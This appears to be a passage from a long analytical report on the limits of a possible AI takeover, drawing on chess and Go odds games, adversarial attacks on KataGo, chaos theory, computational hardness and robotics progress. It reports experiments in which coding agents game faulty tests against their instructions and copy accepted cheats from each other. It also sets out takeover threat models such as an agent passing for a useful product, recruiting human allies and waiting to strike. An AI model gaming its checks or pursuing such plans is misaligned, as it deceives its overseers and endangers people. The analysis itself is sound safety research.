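AI agents can influence each other's behaviour even without a common aim. Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 2026). Most of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The agent could submit correct code and fail the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test required. Its instructions forbade cheating.

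When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could see each other's earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a cheat that an automatic checker had accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the code and the reviewer's decision still cheated.

Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbours but no label showing whether the checker had accepted it. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat and 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

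Vaid suggests two explanations for why agents copy an accepted cheat. They may treat its acceptance as permission, and they often cited this as their reason. The cheat also shows them how to write code that passes. Either could lead many agents to break the same rule without any agreement between them.

A takeover would require much more than this. Each of Vaid's agents could pass its own test without help, so none had to rely on another agent or take a risk for one. They also left their cheats in a record that the whole team could read, whereas Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well until they have a real chance of winning. Cheating was no more common when the cheater posted a message recommending its approach (53 of 84 agents) than when it didn't (54 of 84). Written notes also did little to spread the habit. New agents given only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat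 cheated 39% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first problem had an empty record.

Some agents also worked against the cheating. When one teammate cheated and the cheat was not labeled as accepted, 61 of 80 agents cheated, but only 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning, and 2 after two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the checker had accepted a cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. A conspiracy that included many such agents would be hard to keep secret.

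These experiments all used programming problems with one faulty test, so they don't show how agents would behave with more at stake. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents came closer to a joint strategy when they took part in a break-in at another company.

### Helping to build a more capable AI

Karnofsky's conclusion conflicts with Cohen's view, in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, that human-level AI is an existential threat only if it helps create something more advanced. A large group of human-level AIs could in principle meet Cohen's definition of a dangerous AI, so the two seem to disagree about whether such a group could survive people's attempts to shut it off.

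The danger that Cohen does accept requires much less of the copies. They would not need to share an aim, keep a secret or obtain their own hardware, because developers would supply the machines and ask them to do AI research. A reward-seeking copy would do the work as long as it earned enough reward. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies had around 10,000 employees in 2025, so 7 million digital workers would outnumber them by about 700 to one. If the copies could do this research and it produced a superintelligence with the wrong goals, people could face a single opponent that didn't need the copies to cooperate.

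## How much material advantage can skill overcome?

A superintelligence that took on humanity would probably start with far fewer resources than people have. Nobody has measured how large a deficit skill can overcome in a struggle for control, but chess players have measured this in their own game. A strong chess player can make a game against a weak one fairer by starting without some of their own pieces, which is called giving odds.

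### Chess with missing pieces

Chess uses the Elo rating system, which turns a difference in skill into a prediction. Count a win as 1 and a draw as ½. A player whose rating is d points above the opponent's then has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For a 400-point lead, this is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. For an 800-point lead, it is about 0.99.

Upsets happen even when one player is much stronger. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) shows a young Thai player, Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, beating the grandmaster Andrey Esipenko. Under the Elo formula, an 1858-rated player should score less than one point per hundred games against a player rated 2700, roughly the threshold for a "super-GM". A child's rating often lags behind their real strength, so the true odds were probably better. Upsets matter most if the stronger side has to win many times in a row.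 A player with a 91% chance of winning each game has only about a 39% chance of winning ten in a row.

An amateur chess player rated about 1100 tested how much material advantage skill can overcome by playing Stockfish 14, a free chess program with an estimated rating of 3549, in games where the program started with fewer pieces. With all the pieces on the board, the Elo formula predicts that the amateur would score about one point in 1.3 million games, though nobody can check the formula at a rating gap this large.

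| Missing from Stockfish's side | How the amateur did |
|---|---|
| Queen | Won 9 games out of 10 |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| Rook | Needed about 20 games for a first draw and 30 more for a first win |
| Knight | Lost every game in a few attempts |

At queen odds, the amateur tried to avoid big mistakes and trade pieces whenever possible. By the usual count, in which a queen is worth 9 points and a pawn 1, the amateur started with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, or 30% more. Once both sides had traded all their bishops and knights, the amateur had 27 points to 18, or 50% more, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with.

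Rook odds were much harder for the amateur because a rook usually sits in its corner until late in the game. During the opening, the amateur was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms, and Stockfish often won back most of the missing material before the extra rook could do anything. An army may likewise be worth little if nobody mobilises it until an AI has already taken what it needs.

The experiment refutes the claim that a much better player always wins, whatever the starting position. But the program it used, Stockfish, isn't designed for giving odds. Stockfish chooses its moves assuming the opponent will reply well, and a player without a queen loses against good replies whatever it does. Stockfish therefore does little to favor the moves most likely to confuse an amateur.

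### Programs trained to give odds

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its developers have made versions for giving odds, which model the opponent as a strong but fallible person, avoid trades, and keep the position complicated. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run these programs, explains in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that being behind by 9 to 8 is better than being behind by 5 to 4. For the same reason, an amateur who is ahead benefits from trading pieces.

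*Search-contempt* (2025) reports that earlier odds-chess engines improved as they examined more positions, but only up to a point. After that, they began to play like ordinary engines, which are worse at odds chess. A new search method then gained about 150 rating points against people online. The gain came from a search suited to the task as well as from a player that was already strong.

Even top players have lost games in which they started with a large material advantage. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best blitz players in the world, drew a match at queen odds in one-minute games but lost slightly longer games at knight and rook odds. The forum thread *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) began with a slow match that Benjamin won, and in the same thread Kaufman reported a crushing defeat for Fabiano Caruana, then second in the official world rankings. Leela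 Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes slow games for prize money against club players and masters. Its *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) covers a public challenge in which Leela gave up its queen and the opponent gave up a knight.

| Handicap | Speed | Human opponent | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Knight | Blitz | Caruana | 8.5–0.5 |
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | 14–2 |
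| Knight | Classical | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | 3.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Blitz | Nakamura | 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Classical | 17 players, average rating 2166 | 22–9 |
| Queen for knight | Blitz | Jeffery Xiong, grandmaster | 14–20 |
| Queen | Bullet | Players with online bullet ratings above 3000 | 363–83 |

Each player has about a minute for the whole game in bullet chess, a few minutes in blitz, and an hour or more in classical chess.

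The Elo formula can also convert a score into a rating difference. In Jerusalem, Leela took 71% of the points at rook odds, equivalent to a lead of 155 rating points. Playing at blitz speed without a rook, it therefore performed at a rating of 2166 + 155 = 2321, roughly that of a strong club champion. Kaufman estimates that a fair match in classical chess would need a human rated about 2400 at rook odds and about 2600 at knight odds.

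Time to think greatly helps the side with more pieces. At rook odds, Leela performed at 2909 in blitz, nearly 600 points above its level in classical games. Kaufman wrote in Blass's thread in January 2025 that at queen odds, the best players could win more games than they lost if they had one extra second per move or two minutes on the clock instead of one. If the same is true of a contest with an AI, people would do much better in a slow struggle than in one the AI could finish before they had time to confer.

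Even with enough time, a player has to be accurate. In Jerusalem, nobody beat Leela at rook odds with less than 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90% to 92%. Leela kept the board so complicated that its opponents eventually overlooked something. It rarely won through a single obvious blunder. One serious mistake made the game close enough for further small errors to decide it.

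These results weaken the amateur's conclusion but don't overturn it. An extra queen was enough for a weak player to beat Stockfish, but not for most masters to beat Leela in bullet games. Leela, which exploited human mistakes, could overcome far more missing material than Stockfish, which played soundly. This supports reading "if winning is possible" as "if winning is possible against the actual opponent". Leela still lost to Benjamin at knight odds when he had time to think.

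A deeper disagreement concerns how good people are at the real contest. A knight may be worth around 1,000 rating points to a strong master but only about 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will probably lose a piece soon anyway. One reader of the amateur's experiment suggested that in worldly affairs humanity plays like a four-year-old in their third game of chess, still forgetting half the rules. If so, people might waste even an enormous advantage. But people have practised war, policing and fraud prevention against each other for thousands of years, so they don't seem to be complete beginners.

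### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

In Go, the weaker player can place extra stones on the board before the game begins. In January 2018 Tencent's program FineArt gave two stones to Ke Jie, one of the world's best players, and won. But skill can't overcome an unlimited number of stones. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) says a professional with nine extra stones is practically certain to beat any opponent, human or machine.

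Wang and colleagues also showed that a person could give KataGo, a superhuman program and the strongest Go program available to the public, nine stones and win. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play KataGo repeatedly and learn only from its own moves. This took at most 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and sometimes detected the danger only one move before the capture.

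The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Letting KataGo examine 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, reduced this only to 72%. Yet the adversary was bad at Go and lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and learned to use its trick without a computer. He beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time, and also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

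KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. For the second, a program and its attacker took turns improving for nine rounds. For the third, the researchers built a Go program around a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's design was causing the problem. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

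| Defence | Positions the defender examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training on examples, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on examples, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| The same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

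Most of the attacks were variations on the ring. People found these easy to handle, but the programs did not learn the general idea. The attack in the top row was new, and got KataGo to needlessly give away two stones in a position where the rules then stopped it from recapturing.

Blocking any particular attack took little effort, and searching further sometimes defeated an attacker that had done well against a shallower search, as the 4% in the table shows. But attackers kept finding new ways to win, often with a small fraction of the computing power that had gone into the program they beat.

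KataGo has the kind of odd weakness that Arbital expects even in AIs far above the human level. This gives people some hope against a reward-seeking agent, but the conditions favoured the attackers. They could run KataGo on any position, KataGo did not learn from its losses during the attack, and losing a game did them no harm. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years without finding the ring trick. An agent's developers might have a copy to practise against, but people facing an unfamiliar AI in an emergency would not.

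The same result suggests that banks, governments and human minds can also have weaknesses that go unnoticed. Leela's odds versions already beat masters by steering them into positions that people tend to misjudge. An agent with a good model of its opponents might do the same outside chess.

### When skill puts players in order

Elo ratings can't represent the results among KataGo, the adversary and an amateur. The amateur beats the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur, as in rock-paper-scissors. Each would need a higher rating than the player it beats, which is impossible when the wins form a cycle.

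In 2020 Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues proposed, in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, that how common such cycles are depends on the players' skill. They pictured all the strategies in a game arranged in the shape of a spinning top, where height represents skill and width represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players are trying to lose, widest at middling skill, and narrow again near perfect play. Among very good players, style therefore matters little and the more skilful player usually wins.

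To test this, the researchers created about 1,000 computer players for each of several games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on a tiny 3×3 board. The players differed in how far ahead they searched and in their random choices, and some deliberately tried to lose. After comparing every pair, the researchers found the mixture of players that no single player could beat on average. They set the members of that mixture aside as the top group and repeated the process with the rest. The groups were largest among players of middling strength, as the theory predicts.

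"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games such as Go contain long cycles, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Go has a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The proof uses strategies that no sensible person would play. Two players use their early moves as a code to identify themselves, and one of them then loses on purpose. Because the code can distinguish so many strategies, whoever designs them can decide in advance which ones beat which, in any pattern, including a cycle.

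Wang and colleagues point out that their adversary doesn't fit the expectation that cycles fade among very strong players. One explanation is that the spinning-top experiments used players that searched for generally good or bad moves. None had trained to defeat one particular opponent, so the experiments would have missed this kind of cycle. Another explanation is that KataGo may still be far from perfect play, even though it plays far better than people.

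The premise that the agent would win depends partly on whether a struggle for control is more like chess or more like rock-paper-scissors. Blotto is a simple model of war in which two commanders secretly divide their troops among several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. Czarnecki and colleagues found that Blotto does not have the spinning-top shape. Better players have to mix more strategies.

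Suppose each side has six units to divide among three battlefields. The division (1, 2, 3) loses to (2, 3, 1), because the second commander has more units on the first two fields. Similarly, (2, 3, 1) loses to (3, 1, 2), which loses to (1, 2, 3). No division is best, and as in matching pennies, a commander who chooses unpredictably gives a cleverer opponent little to exploit.

If one commander now has nine units and the other has six, the larger army can put three on each field and will win more fields than it loses, however the smaller army is divided. The smaller army would need eight units to win two fields, four on each. If the larger army has only eight units, no plan guarantees it victory. Intelligence can therefore affect the outcome at one ratio of forces but not at a slightly higher one.

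### Even a perfect general can lose

Real commanders also try to be unpredictable. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay for the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, the political scientist Weisiger (2025) argues that even a perfect intelligence would lose a significant share of its contests for this reason. Weisiger also argues that it would struggle to win decisively against a modern military. The essay is about a country that gains artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals, not an AI acting for itself.

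The essay gives Germany's defeat of France in 1940 as one example. The Germans deceived the Allies into expecting the main attack in the Low Countries and sent their strongest forces through the Ardennes forest instead. If French and British generals had understood this sooner, they could have cut off and surrounded the advancing army. An AGI might have recognised the plan as the best available gamble, but the plan could still have failed.

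The essay's other arguments concern what happens once fighting begins. Modern firepower destroys troops that gather in one place. Defenders can spread out, hide and give up ground to gain time, which makes a breakthrough very difficult. An AGI could perhaps find the way through such a defence that uses the fewest resources, but even that might still require an enormous amount. Acting faster would help, but opponents adapt. In Ukraine, both sides responded to drones with jamming and simple nets. Machines also wear out or get destroyed, so the rate at which factories replace them limits how much an AGI could do with them.

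Weisiger expects an AGI's clearest advantage to be in attacking computer systems. But militaries keep some critical systems physically separate from other networks, and no attacker has a reliable way to reach them. An AI with human helpers might still succeed. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site that was not connected to the internet.

The argument from nuclear weapons applies less well to a reward-seeking agent than to a country with AGI. Such a country would hesitate to attack a nuclear power because even one successful retaliatory strike could destroy a city. An agent has no citizens to protect, and as Goldstein notes, its computers might be inside its opponents' own cities. It would still risk losing the machines and power supplies that deliver its reward, but people might be unwilling to use nuclear weapons on their own territory.

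Skill can win a battle against a larger army without winning the war. In 216 BC, at Cannae, Hannibal surrounded and destroyed a Roman army much larger than his own. He was probably the better general, but Rome could survive mistakes that would have defeated Carthage. It raised more troops, avoided fighting him on his terms and won the war 15 years later.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers and conquered the Aztec capital two years later. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs fought beside him, and smallpox killed many of the defenders. He overcame the difference in numbers largely by recruiting existing local armies. An AI that recruited human allies, as Christiano expects, would not have to build its own army either.

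In 2003 an American-led force smaller than Iraq's army took Baghdad in about three weeks. Weisiger takes this as a warning to any military that fights a modern opponent without being ready. But the United States could not impose the kind of government it wanted in Iraq or Afghanistan, although it had far more military power than its opponents. The Taliban outlasted the United States in Afghanistan and returned to power in 2021.

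Governing people is difficult, which would be a serious problem for an agent that still depended on human workers, but not for one that had automated its power stations and repairs.

### What a board game leaves out

A starting handicap may matter less than how quickly each side can change it. A chess player who starts without a queen can regain one only by getting a pawn to the far end of the board, but outside chess a contestant can earn money, copy itself, build machines or persuade people to change sides. In the Blotto example, nine units were certain to beat six. If one of the nine defects, the numbers become eight against seven, and the larger side is no longer certain to win.

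Chess players can also see the whole board and know when the game has begun. People facing an agent might lack this information, since the agent could pass for a useful product, as in *AI 2027*. More troops or factories won't help people who don't know they need to use them. If people discover the agent early, they may have the equivalent of several extra queens, but they may have no advantage left if it already controls the systems they would use to respond.

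The agent can also wait to attack until its handicap is small, so it is risky to take comfort from how weak an AI would be if it attacked today.

Neither side in a takeover attempt gets a rematch, as chess players do. The amateur needed about 50 games to beat Stockfish at rook odds, and the Leela Chess Zero project notes that Xiong had a losing record on his first day before he won the queen-for-knight challenge. People might not survive enough takeover attempts to learn the same way. But Leela's odds versions had also played more than a million games online by December 2025, which gave the developers plenty of evidence about what works against people. An agent attempting its first takeover would have no comparable record.

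## What limits do physics, computation and missing knowledge set?

An agent that cannot rehearse a takeover has to predict how the world will respond to it. In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a mind that could do this easily, because it would know the position of everything in nature and all the forces acting, and could calculate the entire future from them. Some stories about superintelligence assume something similar. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes one in which an AI confined to a box says something that slightly changes its operator's tone of voice in a later conversation. This sets off a chain of events too complicated for any person to follow, which ends with machines that can kill everyone.

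AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, calls this kind of story ridiculous. It argues that no mind, however intelligent, could plan such a chain of events, because at some point the plan would depend on something nobody can predict.

### Small errors that grow

In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially into large errors in predicting the future. Weather is the standard example. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, point out that atmospheric simulations are fairly good for a few days, but after about 10 days they do worse than a guess from historical averages. Because errors grow exponentially, better measurements help much less than you might expect.

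Suppose that an error doubles every T days, and that a forecast becomes useless when the error reaches size E. If the error starts at size e, this takes

T × log₂(E / e) days.

Making the measurement error e a million times smaller extends the forecast by only T × log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 times the error's doubling time T.

*The Forecast Skill Horizon*, a technical memorandum on weather prediction, cites early estimates that forecast errors double in five days (a 1966 study) or three days (a 1969 study). At those rates, measurements a million times better would extend forecasts by about 100 or 60 days. In 1982 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz lowered the estimate to 1.85 days for northern winters, which reduces the gain to 37 days.

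Even 37 days is too long, because the early models left out small-scale motion, where errors grow faster. Suppose an error takes three days to spread from storms to whole weather systems, 1.5 days to reach the size of a storm from the next scale down, and half as much time for each smaller step. The total is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + …, which never exceeds six days, however small the first error was. If the atmosphere works like this, better measurements cannot extend forecasts beyond a fixed limit. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) cites estimates of this limit that range from 7 to 15 days.

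A more recent result casts some doubt on those estimates. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), researchers used machine learning to adjust the starting conditions of forecasts of past weather, and got useful predictions at least 33 days ahead. But they could find the right adjustments only because they already knew what the weather had done. A study by Selz and Craig, covered in Eos' *AI Meets Its Match*, also found that AI weather models fail to reproduce the way tiny fluctuations grow in the real atmosphere, so these models may make the weather look more predictable than it is.

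Prediction can fail much sooner in other systems. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's round disks. An error the size of an atom becomes as large as a disk after 12 bounces. Nobody can launch a ball with an error smaller than an atom, so no player can plan a shot with many bounces.

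Parts of the human brain may be hard to predict because single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. AI Impacts estimates that prediction errors there typically grow large in less than a second. Where that happens, even the best possible copy of a brain would soon stop doing what the original does. This limit would hold even if nobody regulated brain copying, and it gives some support to Ismail's assumption that a machine cannot predict a person's choices perfectly.

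But an agent may not need to predict individual choices. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) accepts that people do some things predictably, even long in advance. A fraudster who writes to a million people doesn't have to know which thousand will reply. An agent could likewise rely on how people usually behave, though this would be risky if its plan depended on a particular guard or engineer.

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because intelligence matters less for long-term goals. Detailed prediction is impossible for those goals, they said, so people rely on rules of thumb. As evidence, they cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts thinks people are unlikely to be able to compete,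 since they are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and finding good rules of thumb is itself difficult. The Swedish data could also mean that chief executives need charm as well as intelligence, and that few people have a lot of both.

### Steering instead of forecasting

The main reply to the chaos argument is that a contestant doesn't have to predict far ahead if it can correct its course. Suppose a vehicle's distance from its route doubles every day, and an agent can measure that distance to within a metre. An error of one metre grows to more than 1,000 kilometres in 20 days if the agent does nothing, but it never exceeds about two metres if the agent measures and corrects the position every day.

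*chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an essay published online, gives the example of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, which normally swings chaotically but stays upright if vibrated fast enough. The essay also argues that if unpredictable systems made planning useless, people could not plan either, yet they do. To show that a superintelligence couldn't plan much better than people, a sceptic would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularity in the world, which would mean that science is almost finished.

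An agent could also avoid situations it can't predict. A reader of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* commented that control usually works this way, since it is foolish to get into a situation that takes genius to escape. A reader of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggested asking an AI for plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. Cortés could not have known in 1519 that smallpox would reach Mexico the following year. His plans didn't depend on it, but he was in a position to take advantage when it came.

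These replies seem right, but steering requires the agent to see what is happening and act on it before the error grows too large. AI Impacts gives the example of seeding clouds to influence the weather, which takes new adjustments every day. Intervening every day would give people many chances to notice, whereas a single remark to an operator might give them only one. Chaos is therefore a good objection to a takeover by one clever nudge, but a weak one if the agent has lasting access to many systems.

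### Problems that stay hard for any mind

Some problems take an enormous amount of work even when nothing about them is uncertain. Suppose a machine has 100 on-off switches and only one combination of settings starts it. If the only way to find that combination is to try them all, a computer that tried a billion billion per second would need about 40,000 years to get through all 2¹⁰⁰. A computer a million times faster could handle only 20 more switches in the same time. Faster computing therefore has the same poor returns in a brute-force search as better measurement has in a chaotic system.

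Intelligence usually helps by finding a shortcut, but mathematicians have proved that some problems have no fast one. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that, for a version of chess played on boards of any size, any method that always finds the best move takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the size of the board. This limit applies to a superintelligence as much as to a person, because both have to carry out the steps.

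For many other problems, including the most common kinds of scheduling and routing, no known method is fast in every case, but nobody has proved that such a method can't exist. This is the question of whether P equals NP. A sceptic who relies on the difficulty of these problems therefore assumes that an AI will not find a shortcut that people have missed.

The more important weakness of the sceptic's case is that such a proof concerns the worst case. It means that every method is slow on some boards or routes, but it doesn't show how often those come up, or how well a player can do without a perfect answer. Stockfish cannot play perfect chess, but it beats every human player. In 2006 researchers found the shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip, although route-finding is a textbook hard problem. Sudoku is another hard problem. *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* lists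 hard sudoku puzzles alongside the weather and pinball, but a laptop can solve any newspaper puzzle almost instantly.

A contest for control is much more like a chess game than a request for a mathematical proof, because the agent needs a plan that works against the people it actually faces and gets no extra reward for finding the best possible one. So these theorems rule out a perfect player but are almost no help in predicting who would win.

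Computational hardness protects defenders when almost every case of a problem is hard and an approximate answer is useless, as in encryption. A common type of encryption key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. An agent that tried 10³⁰ of them per second would need about 10³⁹ years on average to find the right one, and a key that was nearly right would reveal nothing. Nobody has proved that there is no faster way to break this encryption. However, thieves usually steal the key or deceive someone who has it, and an agent could do the same.

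Computational limits can also hinder an agent that builds helpers. Rice's theorem, the limit on predicting what programs will do, applies equally to an agent checking whether a helper would stay loyal. The agent could avoid the problem by using only programs simple enough to check. People can take the same precaution when they build AI, but programs that simple may not be capable enough for either purpose.

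### Knowledge that only experiments can supply

Thinking alone can't settle a question if the existing evidence fits both answers. This is why the agent in the box-and-camera example has to run its test with the sheet of paper. That experiment takes seconds, but others take much longer. A company testing whether an implant will last ten years inside a patient can speed up the wear in a laboratory, but it can't be sure that it has reproduced everything that happens in a body over that time.

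Rare failures are also slow to measure. To be 95% confident that a machine fails less than 1% of the time, an engineer needs to see it succeed about 300 times in a row, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 5%. Showing that it fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes about 30,000 successes in a row. A very clever engineer might need fewer trials if theory ruled out most kinds of failure. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could not know, likewise predicts that it would be much better than people at designing experiments but would not simply know the results.

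AI has recently contributed most where it needed no new experiments. The Navier–Stokes proof mentioned earlier was mathematics, which a machine can do and check without a laboratory. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, made much slow laboratory work unnecessary in 2020, but it learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had already measured over about fifty years. An AI that learns from such a collection can get very far ahead of the people who made it. This is good evidence that not every discovery has to wait for a new experiment, but much weaker evidence about fields where nobody has collected the data.

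Simulation can replace some trials if the simulator follows the same rules as the world, as it can for Go. Robotics is harder to simulate because friction, soft materials and worn parts are difficult to model. Google says in EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) that unpredictable conditions and the need for a lot of physical data are obstacles, and that efficient modelling and simulation can help with them. The robot maker Apptronik evidently thinks simulation isn't enough yet. It opened a site in Austin, Texas, to collect real-world data for training robots with Google DeepMind, according to Abdullahi's *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* (2026).

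Developers can also run many short trials at once. XDOF, a robotics infrastructure company, can carry out 480 trials a day on six robot workstations. With a hundred times as many workstations, it could carry out 48,000 a day. But adding laboratories would not shorten an experiment that has to run for ten years.

The need for experiments would hold back an agent more if its plan required new technology. Even then, theory can sometimes replace a full test. The designers of the first atomic bombs were confident enough in the simpler uranium design that they never tested a complete bomb before the United States used one on Hiroshima, but they did test the more complicated plutonium design in July 1945. Both bombs still needed huge factories to produce the material. An agent that used only existing technology would avoid most of the experiments, but it would still need control of the equipment.

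### Chips, electricity and human labour

An AI runs on machines that people make, power and repair. Nvidia's H100 chip uses up to 700 watts, so a million of them can draw up to 700 megawatts, excluding cooling, which is most of the output of a large nuclear reactor. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, which rely on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML, built with parts from many other suppliers. If this supply chain stopped working, even an AI that had defeated every army in the world would eventually run out of hardware.

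Losing some supplies would affect an agent much sooner than losing others. If the grid fails, a data centre can run only until its batteries and generator fuel run out. A broken cooling pump can shut down part of a building within minutes. New chips are much less urgent. If 5% of an agent's chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would still be working after 13 years. So the agent would need electricians and mechanics from the first day, but it might have a decade or more to learn to make chips.

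The agent also doesn't need the workers it depends on to support it. Most people at a power station don't know which computers use its electricity, and they would probably keep coming to work if they were paid and nothing seemed wrong. Dependence on human labour protects people only if the workers know about the agent and are willing to stop, or if someone else can cut off its supplies. An agent that had frightened or killed its workers could no longer rely on their labour, which is one reason RAND's study of extinction required the AI to keep operating after society collapsed.

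### What robots could do in November 2026

The dependence on human labour would end if robots could do the work. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable model for turning camera images and instructions into movements. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them into the right containers, succeeding 96% of the time. Another model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands.

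This was a proof of concept. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Google did not disclose how long it lasted, how many attempts the robots made, or how fast the line was moving. If the 96% applies to each bracket, a robot has a 44% chance of placing 20 in a row without a mistake. That would be a serious problem in an unsupervised factory, though less serious if the robot noticed its mistakes and tried again.

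The new model did much better than its predecessor on some household jobs. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the success rate rose from 0% to 93% at closing a toolbox lid, from 29% to 75% at taking down a hanging mug and setting it on a table, and from 0% to 52% at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush.

General-purpose language models can now also control robots by writing and running code. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practised each of ten tasks five times and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

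The results were uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that arrived by conveyor. But across all the models, 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher left only five dishes in the rack, and no laundry attempt ended with an item in the washing machine. A machine with this mix of skills could take over some factory jobs long before it could replace a maintenance crew.

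Tests on physical robots also show weak results but fast improvement. In XDOF's test, a two-armed robot attempts each of 16 tasks 30 times. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts.

*The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that evaluates robot software, covers a harder set of tasks on real robots. The best language model finished only one in ten. Playground calculates that each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost $115, including failed attempts, which accounted for most of the time and money. If progress continues at the pace of the previous three months, the company expects the best model to finish about nine in ten within a year, at about three minutes and $12 each. At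 the pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter. The faster projection relies heavily on two models released eight days apart, so it could easily be wrong, but even the slower one would be a large improvement for a single year.

Factories are adopting humanoid robots more slowly than the test scores are rising. *Après BMW et Mercedes, Volvo fait entrer des robots humanoïdes* (Guyot, 2026) reports that Volvo has begun training Hexagon's robots for repetitive and physically tiring work at its plant in Ghent, Belgium. Volvo wants them working in production by mid-2027.

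These results weaken the claim that AI will need people to do physical work for the foreseeable future, but AI clearly needed them in late 2026. Replacing a transformer in the rain is much harder than picking up brackets, and an agent would need many robots capable of such work. If it took 100 million robots to keep the essential industries running and the world began with 100,000 suitable ones, their number would have to double about ten times. That would take ten years if it doubled every year, or two and a half if it doubled every three months. People would have to build most of the early robots, and might do so willingly, since robots that can run a power station are worth a lot of money to its owner.

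### Limits on both sides

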